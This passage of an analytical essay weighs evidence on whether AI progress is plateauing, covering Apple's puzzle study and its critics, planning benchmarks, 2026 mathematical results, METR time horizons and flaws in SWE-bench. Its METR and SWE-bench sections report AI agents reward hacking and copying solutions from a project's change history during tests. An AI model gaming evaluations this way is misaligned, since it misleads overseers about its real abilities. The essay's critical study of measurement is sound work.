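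Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. That fits Marcus's argument, but the number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty. Every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple pattern, while River Crossing requires searching through possible crossings, most of which break the rules.

### Which objections hold

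*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, is a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. It points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but Apple had counted these cases as failures. The objection is correct, and the revised Apple paper restricts its analysis to fewer than six pairs, but adds that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

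Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a list for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But eight discs need only about 2,550, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that the models stopped before they had to, since some wrote that they were cutting the list short. Stopping early explains some incomplete answers but not illegal moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

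A replication supports Apple on this point. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight discs. Two copies of it working in dialogue did worse and often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

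In the same replication, Gemini could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. This version is easy despite its size, because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, without separating any actor from their agent. Gemini had far more trouble with five pairs and three seats, where few solutions exist.

Lawsen's last main objection was that the models could solve the Tower of Hanoi if they were allowed to write a program. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models succeeded with high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also objected in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* to treating a failure to write out every move as an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning.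 They are right that it does not prove the model could have invented the method, but it does show that the model had the method available and failed at carrying it out by hand. That failure matters much less to someone who can run the program.

Apple's experiment with supplied methods is also weaker than it looks. The prompt gave a step-by-step method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, but for Checker Jumping it gave only a trial-and-error search that backs up whenever it gets stuck, so the model still had to do most of the searching itself.

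### What the collapse measured

Small errors accumulate over long tasks, so performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete five discs about 73% of the time, but eight discs only 8% of the time. *The Illusion of Thinking* offers some evidence that accumulated errors do not fully explain the collapse. Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve discs than with ten, which a constant error rate would not explain. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens also did not prevent the collapse.

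Even so, the collapse was avoidable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, making more than a million moves without a mistake. They asked the model for one move per call, discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as a faulty format, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a four-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million moves, which gives it roughly a 99% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake.

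Small models without special reasoning training were good enough for this. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves, so their result is about execution, not planning. It still means that Apple measured the limits of one model working in one pass, and that ordinary error correction can remove at least some of them.

Kambhampati's own work casts doubt on Apple's finding about falling effort. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) accepts that intermediate tokens improve answers but denies that people can read them as a record of thought, or their number as a measure of effort. In an experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam and Kambhampati trained models on intermediate steps unrelated to the problem, and these models did about as well as models trained on correct steps. If token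 counts do not measure effort, a falling count cannot show reduced effort.

The fall is not universal either. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the number of intermediate tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote rose in proportion to the plan's complexity.

### Newer models on planning tests

The general claim that language models cannot plan is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The largest block-stacking problems had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the standard PlanBench set. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

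In the 2026 version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20. GPT-5 solved 205, one of them with a valid plan of 1,729 steps, far beyond the point where the models Apple tested broke down.

Corrêa and colleagues also repeated Kambhampati's disguise test, replacing every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems, down from 245. In four domains, its intermediate text suggested that it sometimes identified a familiar puzzle from the structure alone, which may have helped it. In the other four, it solved just seven fewer problems in total, a result that retrieval of memorised examples explains poorly.

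Language models still cost much more to run than conventional planners. They need banks of specialised chips, while a conventional planner often solves these problems in seconds on a single processor. Conventional planners are also still clearly better at finding the *shortest* plan, which this test did not require.

### Mathematics and physics in 2026

AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

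By July, the Anthropic model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a certain quantity calculated from the derivatives of a polynomial map is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

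The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, came in November. Williams notes that others have independently verified it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists further results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check.

These results refute the claim that such systems cannot reason at length. A proof fails if one necessary step is wrong, and the systems could not have retrieved these proofs from their training data because the proofs did not exist yet.

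Kambhampati's position is compatible with part of this. He has long recommended pairing a language model with a reliable checker that rejects the model's bad answers. Valmeekam and colleagues report that such a combination had already reached 82% on some of their block-stacking problems. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. But the model still has to come up with a good proof, and Tao's comment on brute force suggests that blind guessing would not have been enough.

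A famous proof is also weak evidence about reliability, because it does not show how many other attempts failed. A success rate on a fixed set of problems is more useful. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, but a closer look showed that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The old criticism that AI is unreliable no longer holds for well-defined calculations of this length.

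### Where the criticism still has force

Performance remains uneven, even among problems that look similar. Corrêa and colleagues used 45 problems in each domain, and an average of their results can obscure large differences between domains.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
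| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Rovers (directing planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 |

Gemini solved nearly twice as many sandwich-making problems (Childsnack) as the planner, but only about half as many rover problems. The models did best on problems where the same pattern of actions repeats. Someone who tested Gemini only on Childsnack and Spanner would have badly overestimated its planning ability.

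Changes that should make no difference can cause errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used a Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disc labels, so that disc 7 might be smaller than disc 4. The prompt explained that the position of the last 1 in a move's binary number identifies which disc to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew longer. The pattern was consistent with small random errors adding up, which is a different weakness from an inability to reason.

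Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy often fell by more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that real reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden drop points to shallow pattern matching. But a small, constant error rate per move also produces a sudden drop in puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disc doubles the number of moves. The paper also contains mistakes, such as a worked water-jug example that stops one pour short of the solution. The results are fair evidence that strong models of early 2026 still failed on long puzzles, but they do little to explain why.

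The effect of disguised names is also shrinking. With disguised names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems than it had with the original names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. All three did worse on the unfamiliar versions, as Marcus predicted, but the trend does not suggest a fixed limit.

Judgment is harder to assess. The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* were well defined, and Erdős had posed the unit distance problem 80 years before a model solved it. Success on such problems is little evidence that a model can decide which questions are worth asking, or notice that a project has gone wrong when no checker exists. A sceptic can reasonably expect models to perform worse at these tasks. But to forecast a plateau, the sceptic would also need evidence that judgment has stopped improving, and METR reported in November 2026 that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks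 too.

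## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons are among the most widely quoted evidence on how fast AI agents are improving. *AI 2027* took its dates largely from METR's trend, which its forecasters recently called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in Transformer. The horizons of new models are still growing, which they would not be if capabilities had reached a plateau. The figures are harder to interpret for ordinary work, because they come from a limited set of tasks, mostly in software, with answers that a program can check.

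### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has four steps:

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170: 66 single steps that take a developer 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and 7 eight-hour problems in machine learning research. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
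2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. These were professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made some 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of a single very slow attempt. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.
3. AI agents attempt each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
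4. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

If t is the length of a task, h the model's 50% horizon and p its chance of success, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

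t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b = 1 and a sixteenth of it if b = 0.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured by the end of 2025. METR first estimated its horizons as almost five hours at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about eleven, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so the human standard is modest. A long task must also be one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as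 one-hour tasks, however many a model solves.

### Results from 2019 to November 2026

In the original study, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The company's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Across the leading models between them, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was well above the trend line and suggested progress might have sped up since 2024.

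In January 2026, METR released a revised set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. The table below shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks and the starting year. Its last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Task set | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
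| Original | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original | 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Revised | 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Revised | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The revised tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The models themselves had not changed, so forecasters should not treat any of these doubling times as fixed.

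The new estimates led some readers to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January data, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and companies could no longer get quick gains by shifting more of their budget to it.

By May 2026 the tasks in the revised set were also too short to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then built longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. That rate is roughly tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived.

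The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The measured horizon is almost four times that. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but growth this fast is hard to reconcile with a plateau. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

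However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in 2023 and 2024 came from crossing this easier range. That cannot explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises almost steadily beyond 30 minutes.

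### Do small errors add up?

A 50% success rate is far too low for most paid work. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of what happens at higher rates. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of getting through then halves over each fixed stretch of time, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. The 50% horizon is the half-life, and the formulas are

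p = (1/2)^(t/h) and t = h × log₂(1/p)

For a horizon of 27 hours, the second formula gives 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours, at 80% success. At 99% it gives 27 × 0.0145 hours, or about 23 minutes, so on this view a system that can sometimes do three days' work is dependable only for tasks that take less than half an hour.

The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts that the 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that measured 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and its 80% horizon was a little over one hour rather than the almost four hours that the half-life model predicts.

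Part of this gap comes from the method. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) showed that a few odd failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. The ratio between the two horizons is then a little over four, which is closer to what the half-life model predicts but still larger.

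For a given 50% horizon, a shallower curve means that a model fails more often on short tasks but succeeds more often on long ones. The next table compares a constant failure rate with METR's formula for a model with a 27-hour horizon. In the METR column, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly as in the original study.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's curve |
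|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 25% | 54 hours | 97 hours |

The figures in the top row are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also tried a survival curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on, with Ord's constant rate as a special case. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard curve did, so the data don't show which one is right.

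Even if the argument from accumulating errors is correct, the errors would only delay highly reliable agents, not prevent them. Under a constant failure rate, the length of task an agent can finish with 99% success must double about six times to grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours, which would take 22 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR found that the 80% horizon had been doubling about as fast as the 50% horizon, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If that holds, highly reliable agents would arrive around two years after unreliable ones that can handle tasks of the same length.

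The half-life model also leaves out recovery from mistakes. An agent that notices an error can repair it, so only the errors it misses are fatal. Suppose an agent would have a horizon of 2.7 hours if every error were fatal. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, fatal errors become ten times rarer and the horizon rises to 27 hours. Catching 95% raises it to 54 hours, and catching 99% raises it to 270. A modest improvement in how well an agent checks its own work can therefore greatly lengthen its horizon.

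Models have become better at correcting their own errors. Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32 by its later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only 2. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were also harder. The voting scheme that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle also corrects errors, but from outside the model.

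Correction only works on errors that the agent, or someone else, can detect. It doesn't help with a task that the model misunderstands every time. METR reports that on tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a perfect checker and unlimited retries, its success rate would rise only from about a half to two thirds. So the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than the random errors that the half-life model describes.

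*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed success rate is an unfair standard for long tasks because people also become less reliable as tasks get longer, and that AI should be compared with the people who attempted the same tasks. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at tasks of a minute or longer. But METR has given this little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. A professional whose job depended on the result would presumably do better, so 51% is a poor benchmark for a workplace.

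### How uncertain the horizons are

The January task set had too few long tasks to measure precisely how long a task the best models can finish. METR's 95% interval for the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that only tasks near that length narrow the interval. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of attempts at tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information. For the same reason, Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

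Many of the human times are also guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. When it compared repeated attempts at the same task, it found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

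METR tested how far such choices could move its estimates:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 25% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Fit a different success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
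| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

Most of these changes lower the estimate, so the published 12 hours was probably too high. Earlier in March, METR had also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter.

Other corrections go the opposite way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR's task lengths leave out people who tried a task and failed. Including them raised horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Their times would then make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend.

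The doubling time matters far more to the debate about a plateau than the absolute length of the horizons. At the present pace, cutting every horizon by 40% would set the trend back by less than three months, and even a tenfold overestimate would set it back by only a year. The measured growth could be consistent with a plateau only if the overestimate grew with each new generation of models, by enough to account for a tenfold rise every year. METR's checks found no error of that kind.

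### Training on the test, and cheating

A model could score well because its developer trained it on the test tasks. About 15% of METR's January tasks were public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate because Opus 4.6 was also strong on other problems that involve optimising a program. Whatever the cause, the size of the drop shows that the estimate for a leading model depends on very few tasks.

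Training on *similar* tasks is a more serious concern, and keeping tasks private does not remove it. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily on software problems with automatic tests, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind. A model that improves through such practice has gained a real skill, but METR is then measuring agents on the kind of work where training is most effective. Their time horizons on other work may be much shorter.

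Agents can also score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such attempts. The result can depend mostly on how these attempts are scored, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported. When METR counted the model's flagged attempts as failures, its standard practice, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of existing models, which makes the lowest figure the most believable.

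### Tidy tasks

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and the cooperation of other people. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their performance on the messier tasks had improved at a similar rate and showed no sign of levelling off. This is only limited evidence that the trend extends to real work, much of which is messier than any task in the set.

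People who know a project finish tasks on it much faster. On a small number of real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, an experienced maintainer would finish it in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. An employer deciding whether to replace an established employee should use that range, though the 27-hour figure might be reasonable for deciding whether to hire a freelancer.

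METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In later work, METR found that AI performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's are more than 30 times those that OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work.

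These objections weaken the inference that an AI with a long horizon can automate a profession. They give much less support to a forecast of a plateau, because performance on messy tasks has so far followed a similar trend from a lower level. Someone who expects disappointment could still argue that the lag will delay automation by years. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a 30-fold gap would close in about a year and a half, but only if horizons in real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks.

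### Tests of judgment

Developers cannot easily use reinforcement learning to teach a model to choose research directions, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. METR's November update included tasks that call for this kind of judgment.

In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also quotes METR's own, more favourable grades, in which newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a design above the bar ought to have some use. METR's wording is the better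 guide, and it describes work that is only just good enough.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This result is a useful counterweight to the year's mathematical proofs, because a philosophical argument can be logically valid and still rest on a premise that no sensible person should accept.

Sceptics can fairly cite both results as evidence that AI's judgment trails far behind its coding. The improvement in evaluation design is evidence against the stronger claim that judgment isn't improving at all. But it is a single step on a coarse scale, scored by a small group of specialists, and a doubling time can't be calculated from it. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised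 that models fell short on them.

METR had already begun to look beyond its horizon tasks when it assessed particular models. For its September assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project with a written report and a benchmark of conceptual argument. This evidence covers more of what researchers do, but it is harder to compare across models, and much of it depends on what a company chooses to share. METR's time horizons would probably show a stall in coding within a few releases, but a stall in judgment could go unnoticed for much longer.

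## Programming: test scores, accepted code and finished software

Programming is a good field for checking whether benchmarks overstate progress, because programmers leave detailed records of what they wrote, who checked it and whether anyone used it. These records indicate that AI agents are much less useful than their test scores suggest, though their usefulness has been rising quickly.

### How SWE-bench works

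Many forecasts, including *AI 2027*, have used SWE-bench scores to track progress in coding. The benchmark, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from a real bug report or feature request, called an issue, that the project has since resolved.

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. It writes a change to the code. In a real project, a programmer submits such a change as a "pull request", and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it into the main code.
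3. A program applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which guards against breaking something else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Some of the original problems were too vague to solve or had unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on that set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the answers in training and that many of the tests were faulty.

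### Answers in the training data

The issues and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code, so models may have seen the answers before they are tested. This is known as contamination. OpenAI checked for it by having GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification code.

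In another case, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. The setting still appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, along with roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised scores overall, but it found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If contamination explains all 31, it added about six percentage points to the model's score. That is enough to distort a comparison between two leading models, but far too little to explain most of the progress since 2023.

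Agents can also find the answer during the test. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, from its rankings in June 2026. Some models had copied the solution from the project's change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Tests that fail good code and pass bad code

OpenAI also audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that nobody could infer from the problem description, such as a specific function name. Others checked for features that the description didn't mention.

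That comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. At least part of this apparent plateau in coding ability came from a shortage of fair problems left to solve. Epoch AI has called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. That may be reasonable for the set as a whole, but the errors matter much more once models have solved most of the sound problems.

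OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% are unsolvable.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer.

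The flaws still cannot explain the whole rise. In the worst case for progress, where the early model solved no broken tasks and the later one passed all of them, the score on the sound tasks would have risen from 33% to 72%. Contamination could have inflated the second figure, but it would have to be very widespread to cancel a gain that large.

Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and the agent overtook a version of Claude Code.

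### What maintainers would accept

Even perfect tests would not measure everything a maintainer cares about. Like METR's tasks, SWE-bench includes only work that a program can grade, but maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and is easy for the next person to change.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference between test scores and accepted code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance scored 50%.

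After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The acceptance rate was, on average, 24 percentage points below the test score. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug.

The maintainers also looked at a few changes that had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one. OpenAI found overly strict tests far more often because it had picked problems that a strong model kept failing. On ordinary problems, the tests seem more likely to be too lenient.

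The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so the rejections don't show that AI can do only half of what its scores suggest. METR itself thinks better instructions would fix many of the rejected changes.

The review is also poor evidence that real ability is levelling off. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The human-written changes in the sample averaged only about 17 lines, so the review provides little evidence about large projects.

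### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 to test whether AI saves time on real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on well-known projects they regularly contributed to. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

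The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

The slowdown may not apply to many other programmers. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, which left AI less to add, and they mainly used Claude models from early 2025. The error in their estimates is the more lasting lesson, because many claims about AI and productivity rest on asking people how much time they save.

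METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original group and 4% less for the new recruits. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more, respectively, so both include zero.

By then, however, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one participant finished none of the tasks that excluded AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

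In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so the total falls from 100 hours to 78. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5% instead of 22%.

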